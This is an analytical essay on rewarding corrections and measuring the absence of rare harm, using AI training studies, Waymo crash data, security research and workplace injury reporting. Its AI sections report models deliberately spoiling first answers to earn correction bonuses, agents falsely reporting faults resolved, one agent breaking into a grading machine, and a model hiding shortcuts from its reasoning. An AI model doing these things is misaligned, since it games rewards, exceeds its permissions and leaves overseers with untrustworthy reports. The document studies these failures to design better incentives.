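Ordinary training improved both attempts, but the model learned to give its best answer first and then leave it alone. The researchers' method, called SCoRe, therefore adds a bonus for improvement. Let r₁ and r₂ be the scores of the two attempts, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first attempt earns r₁, and the second earns

r₂ + a(r₂ − r₁),

where a is a constant that Kumar and colleagues set to 10. The two attempts together then earn the following.

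| First answer | Second answer | Total | Total if a = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong | Right | 1 + a | 11 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 − a | −9 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 |

When a is greater than 1, a wrong answer followed by a right one earns more reward than two right answers. A model that maximised its total reward would get the first answer wrong on purpose if it was confident it could correct it.

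The bonus is a signed-change score, so it adds up to the final state minus the starting state. This should make cycles unprofitable, but the model can still gain by getting its first answer wrong and then correcting it, because the first answer sets the starting state. The agents looking after the website could not choose their starting state, since every site was working when they arrived. Starting the count at zero, before the first answer, would remove the problem. A right first answer would then earn a bonus, and two right answers would earn 2 + a, one point more than a correction.

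### Why SCoRe's first answers didn't get worse

Kumar and colleagues avoid the problem by training each attempt only on its own reward. Only r₁, not the bonus, affects how the model learns to write first answers, so a right first answer is always worth more than a wrong one.

SCoRe sets the discount factor g between the attempts to 0. With a higher g, two right answers would give the first attempt a return of 1 + g, and a wrong answer followed by a right one would give it g(1 + a). The wrong first answer is worth more whenever g × a is greater than 1, which with a at 10 means any g above 0.1. Kumar and colleagues tried a g of 0.8, but with a at 1, so the model still had no reason to give a wrong first answer. It went back to leaving its answers unchanged.

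A model must also be able to correct an answer to gain reward by spoiling it. On the maths problems, the trained model corrected just 14.5 per cent of its wrong first answers, presumably because it didn't know how to solve most of the others. If the total reward had counted towards the first attempt, spoiling a right answer would have increased the reward as long as the correction worked at least about 16 per cent of the time, which should be easy for a model that already knows the right answer.

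During the first half of training, SCoRe rewards only the second attempt. It therefore has another safeguard, a penalty that keeps first answers close to what the original model would have written.

First-attempt accuracy on the maths problems rose from 52.6 to 60.0 per cent. It also reached 60.0 per cent when the researchers left out the bonus, so the bonus doesn't seem to have lowered it. On a set of programming problems, first-attempt accuracy fell from 53.7 to 52.4 per cent, but that is a difference of two problems out of 164.

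### Models that spoil their first answers

In *PAG*, Jiang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) describe what happened when they removed a similar protection. Their model answers a maths problem, judges whether its answer is right, and tries again only if it decides the answer is wrong. Normally, each answer and each judgement earns a point if it is right, and later points don't count towards earlier steps.

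In one experiment on a small model with 1.5 billion parameters, Jiang and colleagues stopped rewarding the first answer for being right and instead credited it with the point the model earned for judging that answer correctly. The model came to call almost every first answer wrong. They explain that it could now earn a point by giving an arbitrary answer and then correctly rejecting it. Accuracy after the second attempt kept rising as usual, so anyone who looked only at the final answers would have missed the problem.

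This is close to a self-made fault, but the researchers had deliberately given no reward for the first answer, so the model lost nothing by spoiling it. The model also didn't need anything like a plan, because training strengthens any behavior that happens to earn points.

The same behaviour has appeared without anyone trying to produce it. In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) wanted to stop models from abandoning right answers when somebody disagrees with them. Their model gives an answer, argues against it, judges whether the opposing answer is right, and then gives a final answer. They point out that rewarding corrections gives a model an incentive to worsen its first answer so that there is always something to correct, and write that this exploit "has been observed in this codebase". The report is first-hand, but it is hard to assess because their appendix on the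 subject doesn't say how often the exploit happened, or which model and reward produced it.

The reward they published leaves almost nothing to gain from the exploit. They train the first and final answers as a single sequence, so, unlike in SCoRe, the reward for the final answer also affects how the model writes the first. A right first answer and a right final answer earn 1 point each, and a right ruling earns 0.4. If the first answer and the opposing answer were both wrong, a right final answer earns 2 points instead. A model that is right throughout gets 2.4 points, and one that recovers from a wrong first answer also gets 2.4 at most. If a right first answer earned any less, the model could score higher by deliberately getting it wrong.

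### The controls and their limits

Abbasloo and Cheng found that first answers did not get worse during training. The table shows average first-answer accuracy over nine benchmarks for the two models they trained. They also ran SCoRe themselves, with a = 10.

| Percentage of first answers right | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.3 | 27.0 |
| Trained for accuracy alone | 54.1 | 37.0 |
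| Trained with their method | 55.6 | 36.9 |
| Trained with SCoRe | 55.3 | 32.9 |

The researchers treat this as a control, not a result, because accuracy rose regardless of the reward. The most useful comparison is with training for accuracy alone, which doesn't reward a model for spoiling anything. Their method does slightly better than this training on one model and about as well on the other.

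SCoRe is about four points behind on Gemma. That might be a mild form of the exploit, but its accuracy varied a lot from run to run, and SCoRe rewards first answers only in the second half of training. I would not put much weight on the gap.

They also checked whether the model was just copying the opposing answer. It did so 69 per cent of the time when only the first answer earned a reward, but around 40 per cent when the ruling earned one. Badly formatted answers, another possible way to exploit the scoring, were rare.

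Abbasloo and Cheng acknowledge that a model could pass all these checks by refusing objections it should accept. They penalise such refusals in the reward and measure them separately, and the results justify the concern. After training, Qwen3-8B kept a right answer against a wrong challenge 88.9 per cent of the time, up from 53.3 per cent. But when the challenge was right and its answer wrong, it ended with the right answer only 53.3 per cent of the time, down from 84.1 per cent. The controls also rely on averages, which is a weakness because a model could spoil a few easy answers and still raise its average by improving on hard ones.

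### When a late correction pays as much as an early one

A model can also neglect its first attempt without sabotaging it. *Progress-SQL* (2026) describes a model that turns questions into database queries and can correct a faulty query over several turns. A correct query normally earns less reward the later it comes. When the researchers removed this reduction, the average number of turns fell at first and then climbed back to a high level. The model also did much worse when it had only one attempt.

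The explanation in *Progress-SQL* is that late corrections were now rewarded as much as early ones, so the model had less reason to get the query right first time. A reward that many designers would think harmless therefore led the model to neglect prevention. However, the training also became less stable, which may account for part of the damage.

The coding agents that left faults in their own code for later tasks are a similar case outside training. But nobody has traced that neglect to a reward for fixes, and the agents may not have noticed the faults.

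### Restoring a failing service

*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on work much like that of the website's repairer. The researchers introduced faults into three applications (a chat service modelled on Slack, an online shop and a business-records system) and gave each agent an hour to restore the service while simulated users kept sending requests. In one task, the database cannot save anything and the queue of background jobs runs out of memory.

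The researchers ran ten models on 20 tasks, for 3,000 trials in all. GPT-6 Astra did best, passing 59 per cent of its trials, and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54 per cent. The weakest model passed 26 per cent.

The graders ignore what the agent reports. After the agent stops work, they measure speed and errors for three minutes under fresh traffic. They also restart the affected service, or repeat whatever triggered the fault, to see whether the repair still works. They then check that the agent changed only what it was allowed to change and left the data intact. The agent can't see any of these checks and must pass them all.

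Fu and colleagues classified 1,948 failures. In 782 of them (40 per cent), the repair was in place when the agent declared the job finished but didn't survive a restart or the next trigger. A grader who checked only at that point could have counted many of these as successes.

Most of them were probably honest mistakes. To look for deliberate ones, the researchers asked four AI models to read the records and rate how suspicious each agent's behaviour was. The most serious category covers strategies meant to pass the checks instead of repairing the service, such as knowingly choosing a temporary recovery over a durable fix. Of the 2,272 trials that all four models rated, the two Claude models put none in this category, Gemini 3.8 Flash put 1.0 per cent there, and GPT-6 Astra put 3.2 per cent there, or about 73 trials. If the ratings are right, knowingly temporary repairs occurred in at most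 3.2 per cent of these trials, but the models disagreed widely. The share of trials they found at all suspicious ranged from 15 to 68 per cent.

A smaller experiment supports the innocent explanation. Fu and colleagues altered one task so that a hidden process restored the fault about once a second, which made a lasting repair impossible. In 11 of 17 trials, the agent reported that it had resolved the fault, and all 11 were graded as failures. Each time, it had run a single test, which happened to succeed in the second before the fault came back.

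In an earlier version of the tasks, the researchers had left out information the agent needed to submit its work. Claude Opus 5 broke into the machine that did the grading instead of completing the task. This attack on the grading system is harder to excuse, even though the test was faulty.

*Incident-Arena* doesn't show whether agents would break a service in order to repair it. The researchers caused the faults, and each agent handled only one incident, so it had nothing to gain from creating another. The study tested finished models, so it also doesn't show what in their training led them to stop too early. A direct test would put an agent in charge of a working service for weeks and reward it for each repair. None of these studies did that, so the evidence that models create faults themselves comes from models spoiling their own answers to questions, where nobody was relying on the first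 answer.

### Choosing a remedy

Scoring only the final state removes any reason to cause a fault. Jiang and colleagues tried rewarding only the last step, whether that was an answer or a judgement. Their model's first answers improved, but it learned to approve every one of them and never revise.

In *S²R*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) first showed their models examples of checking and correcting, then compared two rewards. One gave a point for a right final answer and took one away for a wrong one. The other scored every answer and every check along the way by the same rule. Scoring only the final answer gave higher average accuracy on two of three models, by 2.1 and 0.4 percentage points, and was 0.1 points behind on the third. It is probably the better choice for a maths problem, where only the last answer matters, but it would suit a live website badly because it ignores the harm done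 before the repair.

Penalising the first error deals with that only if the penalty is large enough. If somebody added up the points that Ma and colleagues give for each step, a model that answers correctly and confirms the answer would earn 2 points. A model that answers wrongly would lose 1, then earn 1 each for spotting the mistake, correcting it and confirming the correction, which also makes 2. The credit for spotting the error would cancel the penalty for making it. The tie does no harm in their training, because they judge each step on its own reward. In SCoRe's total, the penalty for a wrong first answer would have to exceed 9 points to remove the advantage of the exploit, and that would offset most of the bonus.

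Kumar and colleagues' solution is to stop later rewards from counting toward earlier steps. This takes fewer resources but works only in training. An employer can't do the same with a contractor, because a contractor who breaks the site on Monday and repairs it on Tuesday will consider the total pay for both days.

Checking again later is the best defence against temporary repairs, and *Incident-Arena* shows that even a restart and three minutes of traffic can expose many of them. But a later check doesn't reveal who caused the fault, so an agent that breaks something and then repairs it properly would still pass. An agent trained against a three-minute check might also learn to make repairs that last four minutes. A longer wait would make that harder, but the designer would get fewer results from the same computing time, and a month-long check would be useless for most training.

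## What it costs to measure the absence of harm

Anyone who rewards harm-free conditions must wait a long time before the absence of a rare harm is convincing, and even a month is too long for most AI training. After the wait, the record may still owe a lot to luck or leave out hidden harms, and checking it costs money. How much these problems matter depends mainly on how rare the harm is.

### The rule of three

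Suppose harm has the same small chance p of occurring in each of n trials, such as days, miles or requests, and that one trial doesn't affect another. The chance that all n trials pass without harm is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

To find the largest risk that a clean record leaves plausible, statisticians look for the p that would produce such a record only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np is about 3 and

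p ≈ 3/n.

By the *rule of three*, after n trials without harm we can be 95 per cent confident that the risk per trial is no more than about 3/n. A website that has run for 100 days without a fault could still have a 3 per cent chance of failing each day, which would mean about 11 faults a year. The true risk may be much lower, but 100 days is too short to show it.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, of the research organisation RAND, asked in *Driving to safety* (2016) how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers. American roads had 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven in 2013. Setting 3/n equal to that rate gives an n of 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to drive that far.

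One death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles, and two would raise it to 578 million. Even that would show only that the cars were no deadlier than human drivers. To estimate a death rate of this size to within 20 per cent, researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

More common harms take much less driving to measure. Americans reported 77 injuries per 100 million miles in the same year, so just under 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show an injury rate as low as theirs.

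### What 271 million miles can show

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has almost reached Kalra and Paddock's figure. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers on ordinary streets in the same areas. The crash counts below are derived from the reductions it publishes.

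| Crashes over 271.3 million miles | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

The estimated reduction in serious crashes has been fairly steady. It was 92 per cent in Waymo's update at about 170 million miles and 94 per cent in its June update at more than 220 million (Waymo, 2026). Three crashes is a small number, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap between that and the expected number. The upper end of the 95 per cent margin of error is about nine crashes, which would still be 85 per cent fewer than expected.

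Federal rules require Waymo to report even minor collisions, while the figures for human drivers come from police records, which miss an estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for this. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 per cent, instead of 82. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries, so the comparison probably understates its advantage there.

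Comparing crash rates can also mislead if they use different units. In 2022 American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A taxi company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so comparing its rate with the national rate of 1.9 crashes would make an average fleet look nearly 1.8 times as dangerous as other traffic.

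Some harms are still too rare to judge. At the national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over Waymo's distance, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of showing a lower rate with 95 per cent confidence. Waymo doesn't yet publish a separate comparison for fatal crashes. Its figures for head-on collisions that set off an airbag are also still inconclusive, with nine against an expected 13. Waymo leaves out freeways because it has driven too little on them, and its current cities get no appreciable snow. According to analysts cited by Quartz (2026), the cars also travel only on city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

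Simulation can provide evidence about deaths sooner. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced each driver in turn with the company's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the driver who had to respond. This is encouraging, but human drivers had caused every crash in the set, so a simulation built from these crashes can't include a mistake that only a computer would make.

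### Clean years and careless teams

Waymo drives more than 4 million miles a week, and few organisations could observe their own work on that scale. A company with one security team, for example, observes one team-year of work each year.

When harms occur at random and independently, the number in a year follows a *Poisson distribution*. If the average is m, the chance of a year with none is e^(−m). Suppose a careful team averages one serious break-in every five years (m = 0.2) and a careless team averages three (m = 0.6). The careful team then has an 82 per cent chance of a clean year, and the careless team has a 55 per cent chance. If an owner employed one of each for a year, the results would be as follows.

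| Result after one year | Chance |
|---|---|
| Both teams clean | 45% |
| Only the careful team clean | 37% |
| Only the careless team clean | 10% |
| Neither team clean | 8% |

So one year's record ranks the teams correctly just over a third of the time and in the wrong order a tenth of the time, even though one team is three times as safe as the other.

Noise also weakens the incentive. If the owner pays $10,000 for a clean year, the careful team collects about $8,200 a year on average and the careless one $5,500. Being careful therefore earns a team an extra $2,700 a year, and if the extra work costs more than that, the team has no financial reason to do it. The owner could raise the bonus, but much of the extra money would go to careless teams that had been lucky.

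Comparing the teams over ten years would help a great deal. The careful team would have fewer break-ins in about 90 per cent of such comparisons, but most of its members would probably have left by then.

A break-in is stronger evidence about whether a team is careless than a year without one. If half of all teams are careless, a year without a break-in lowers the chance that a particular team is careless only from 50 per cent to 40, while a year with a break-in raises it to 71 per cent.

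### Can a clean record prove security?

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argues in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016) that although a break-in shows a computer system to be insecure, no observation can show that one is secure, because a break-in may not have happened yet. Herley had used a six-letter password at a large online shop for fifteen years without trouble, but even this doesn't refute the claim that somebody will eventually guess it.

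As a result, precautions accumulate. When researchers discover or even imagine a new attack, organisations have a reason to add a defence, but a period without attacks, however long, doesn't give them a reason to remove one. Herley concludes that organisations can't correct the mistake of adding unnecessary defences or work out which defences matter most. That helps explain why wasteful prevention is so hard to identify, as it was after the Y2K repairs.

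Herley considers two ways around the problem. An owner could define security as meeting a list of goals, which an inspector can check, but an attacker may use a route that the list leaves out. The owner could instead ask for a proof that a break-in is impossible, but any such proof has to start from assumptions about what attackers can do. A successful attack will eventually reveal an assumption that underestimates their abilities, but nothing will ever reveal one that overestimates them.

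Proofs and inspections can still show that a defence is enough against a particular attack. Herley warns against treating such a defence as the only way to be safe. A random password of 40 characters is enough to stop guessing, but nobody can show by observation that passwords need to be that long. An organisation that makes every sufficient defence compulsory may end up with rules that no system can satisfy all at once.

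The argument applies to claims with no time limit, so it is a weaker objection to state-based objectives than it might seem. Unlike "someone will break in," the claim "someone will break in during 2027" can be proved false. A contract that pays for each year without a break-in therefore sets a condition that can be checked, at least in principle, without proving that the system is secure.

However, Herley assumes that people recognise a bad outcome when it occurs. The government organisation in CISA's test didn't, so it would have claimed its bonus. The rule of three also treats past trials as a fair guide to future ones. That is reasonable for Waymo's cars in Phoenix, where traffic changes slowly and other drivers aren't trying to cause crashes. Intruders look for whatever the defenders have missed, so a thousand failed attacks of a familiar kind are weak evidence that a new kind will fail.

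*Guarantees in Security* (2024) is more constructive. It compares security claims to scientific theories, which the philosopher Karl Popper thought must improve as people find counterexamples. Someone has to look for those counterexamples, and bug hunters and people who run drills already do.

### Injuries that nobody reports

A bonus for an injury-free month rewards workers for not reporting an injury as well as for avoiding one. In March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers and injured 180. The refinery had tied workers' bonuses to low rates of injury and illness, according to *Better OSHA Guidance Needed on Safety Incentive Programs* (2012), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office. An independent panel later found that workers had feared reprisals for reporting risky conditions. That doesn't show that the bonuses stopped workers from reporting,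 and even a complete count of cuts and falls might have given little warning of an explosion.

GAO estimated that 22 per cent of American manufacturers rewarded workers for low injury rates in 2010. It estimated that 14 per cent rewarded particular behaviour, such as pointing out a hazard, and some did both. Employers also have reason to prefer fewer recorded injuries, because OSHA, the federal workplace safety regulator, uses their records to decide which sites to inspect, and insurers use injury rates to set premiums.

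Experts and industry officials told GAO that rewards for low rates may discourage reporting, but the research doesn't clearly support this. GAO found only six studies of the effects of safety rewards. Two of these looked at reporting, and neither found a relationship between rewards and reporting.

A later survey suggests that punishment discourages injury reporting more than rewards do. Lipscomb, Nolan and colleagues (2013) questioned 1,020 apprentices anonymously for *Safety, Incentives, and the Reporting of Work-Related Injuries Among Union Carpenters*. Fewer than half said their workplace reported most injuries, according to Safety+Health's *Fear of discipline may discourage injury reporting*. Rewards for avoiding injury made no measurable difference to reporting, but workers reported injuries 50 per cent less often where employers disciplined people for getting hurt.

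An effect that large would spoil most comparisons. Suppose two building sites each have 20 injuries a year. If workers at one report ten and workers at the other report only five because they fear discipline, the harsher site appears twice as safe. This was a survey of what apprentices had noticed, so it can't establish cause. Harsh employers may differ in other ways, and a worker who had given up reporting might also describe the employer as harsh. The finding about rewards is also hard to generalise, because a modest prize may discourage reporting less than a large bonus would.

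In October 2018 OSHA told American employers that they could withhold these bonuses after a reported injury if they took adequate precautions to ensure that workers felt free to report, according to Safety+Health's *Safety incentive programs*. An employer could meet this condition by also paying workers who identify hazards, although workers might then report many trivial ones.

AI training can produce concealment without any fear of discipline. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that put direct pressure on what a model wrote in its reasoning. Terms associated with taking shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

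### Estimating what remains from random samples

A measurer who looks for harm doesn't rely on people reporting it. Large social media companies do this with posts and videos that break their rules. They also count the items they remove, but this event-based score can rise either because moderators have improved or because users are posting more abuse.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, estimates *prevalence*, the share of all views that are of content that breaks a given rule. Reviewers label what viewers saw in a random sample of views. YouTube's *violative view rate* applies the same idea to videos. For the last quarter of 2020, YouTube put the rate at 16 to 18 in every 10,000 views.

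The number of harmful posts a platform acts against and how often people see such posts can move in opposite directions. Between the third and fourth quarters of 2020, the number of hateful posts Facebook acted against rose from 22.1 million to 26.9 million, while its estimate of how often people saw such posts fell from 10 or 11 in every 10,000 views to 7 or 8. An outsider couldn't tell from the first figure alone whether users were better off.

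A sampled rate gives credit for prevention. If software blocks a video before anyone watches it, or a warning persuades someone not to upload it, the video adds nothing to the rate. Prompt removal also lowers the rate, because a video that stays up for an hour usually gets fewer views than one that stays up for a week. Since the sample is random, moderators can't improve the result by choosing easy cases.

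The main expense is labelling. Suppose the true rate is 17 in 10,000 and a company wants to know it to within 1 in 10,000, with 95 per cent confidence. A simple random sample would need about 650,000 views. If a reviewer took a minute over each and cost $20 an hour, labelling them would take around 10,900 hours and cost $217,000. The company can reduce this by sampling more heavily from views that its software finds suspicious and correcting for that in the calculation.

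Measurement costs more as prevention succeeds, because a rarer harm takes more labels to measure. To estimate a rate to within a tenth of its value, the company needs about 226,000 labels when the rate is 17 in 10,000, but 2.3 million when it is 1.7 in 10,000. By the rule of three, the company needs 3 million labels without a single case before it can say that a harm affects no more than one view in a million.

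Accuracy also becomes harder to achieve. If reviewers wrongly flag one harmless view in every 1,000, a true violation rate of 17 in 10,000 will look like 27. A second reviewer could check every flagged view, which takes little work because there are few of them. Finding the violations that the first reviewer missed would require reviewing all the other views again.

Sampling takes much less work when harm is common. The Intercom client who checked 40 conversations found that Fin had resolved 17.5 per cent of them, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. Checking 1,000 would have reduced the margin to 2.4 points but taken one person 50 hours, at three minutes per conversation.

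The companies that run these platforms also decide what counts as a violation. A narrower rule can lower the violation rate without changing what users see. When Meta relaxed its rules on hateful speech in January 2025, some posts stopped counting as violations. An outside auditor with access to the posts could relabel a sample under the old rules to separate the effect of the rule change from any change in what users see.

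A rate per view also doesn't distinguish between a mild insult and a film of a murder. A view of either adds one to the count, so a company could lower its rate by concentrating on mild but popular violations. Separate rates for each kind of harm would reveal this, although the worst kinds are usually the rarest and so need the largest samples.

### Near misses, pooled records, independent sensors and audits

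Owners have several ways to shorten the wait or expose concealment, but few methods do much of both.

A *near miss* is an event that could easily have caused serious harm but didn't, such as an intruder getting into one computer and no further. If near misses are 50 times as common as the harm itself, an owner can learn about them 50 times as fast. But the ratio may differ between agents. In Waymo's comparison, about one in 18 injury crashes is serious for human drivers, compared with one in 61 for Waymo. Applying the human ratio to Waymo's 183 injury crashes would give about ten serious ones, when there were actually three.

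That error would have been on the cautious side, but the opposite error is also possible. A team might prevent hundreds of small faults with an automatic system that occasionally brings down the whole site. Near misses are also easier to hide than injuries, because they don't require medical treatment. Near-miss counts, like drill results, are probably most useful when little money depends on them.

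Pooling increases exposure by combining the records of many teams, sites or versions of a product. Ten similar teams give an owner as much evidence in one year as one team would in ten. But the result is an average and may not apply to any one team, site or version. Waymo reached 271 million miles by combining every version of its software. A version that was as dangerous as a human driver and ran for one week, over 4 million miles, would on average cause less than one serious crash. That danger could easily go unnoticed in the total, so Waymo relies on other tests before it releases each version.

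Researchers can also pool crash data across companies. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the types of crash reported by every American operator of driverless cars with those of human drivers. The comparison doesn't require mileage, which not all operators publish, but it can't show whether crash rates rose or fell. If a company halved every kind of crash except rear-end collisions, those would make up a larger share of its crashes without becoming more frequent. A bonus based on pooled data would also be a weak incentive, because each company would get only a small part of the credit for its own improvement.

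Sensors reduce the need to rely on people's honesty. Waymo's cars record knocks that a human driver might never mention, and 41 per cent of its reported collisions changed each vehicle's speed by less than one mile an hour. But Waymo owns the sensors, so records kept by someone with different interests provide a better independent check. People have a strong incentive to claim when a taxi injures them or damages their cars. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88 per cent fewer property-damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims than the overall driving population, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Waymo collaborated with the reinsurer Swiss Re on this analysis, but a company would find it much harder to suppress a stranger's claim than an entry in its own log.

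Comparing two incomplete records can also help estimate how much both have missed. Kreshpaj, Bodin and colleagues (2021), in *Under-reporting of non-fatal occupational injuries*, used this method with Sweden's national register of workplace injuries and an insurer's records. The estimate will be too low if the same frightened workers avoid both.

A random audit can be cheap because it needs only a small sample. Suppose an auditor picks 60 clinic visits for work injuries at random and finds all 60 in the employer's log. By the rule of three, the auditor can then say with 95 per cent confidence that the log leaves out no more than about 5 per cent of such visits. Sixty visits are enough because the auditor is looking for widespread concealment, which is easier to detect in a small sample than a rare injury.

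The threat of an audit may also deter managers from hiding injuries, if the penalty is large enough. If a manager gains $1,000 by hiding an injury and auditors would find one hidden injury in 20, the penalty must exceed about $20,000. It should fall on managers who hide injuries, not on workers who get hurt, because the carpenters' answers suggest that disciplining injured workers reduces reporting.

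A sensor records every event of the kind it can detect, while an auditor sees only a sample but can ask about harms that nobody thought to install a sensor for. A website's owner could easily afford both an outside service that loads the site every minute to check that it works and an auditor who phones a few dozen random customers to ask what went wrong that month. Neither would help much with a disaster that happens once in fifty years, so the owner would still have to depend on drills and inspections for that.
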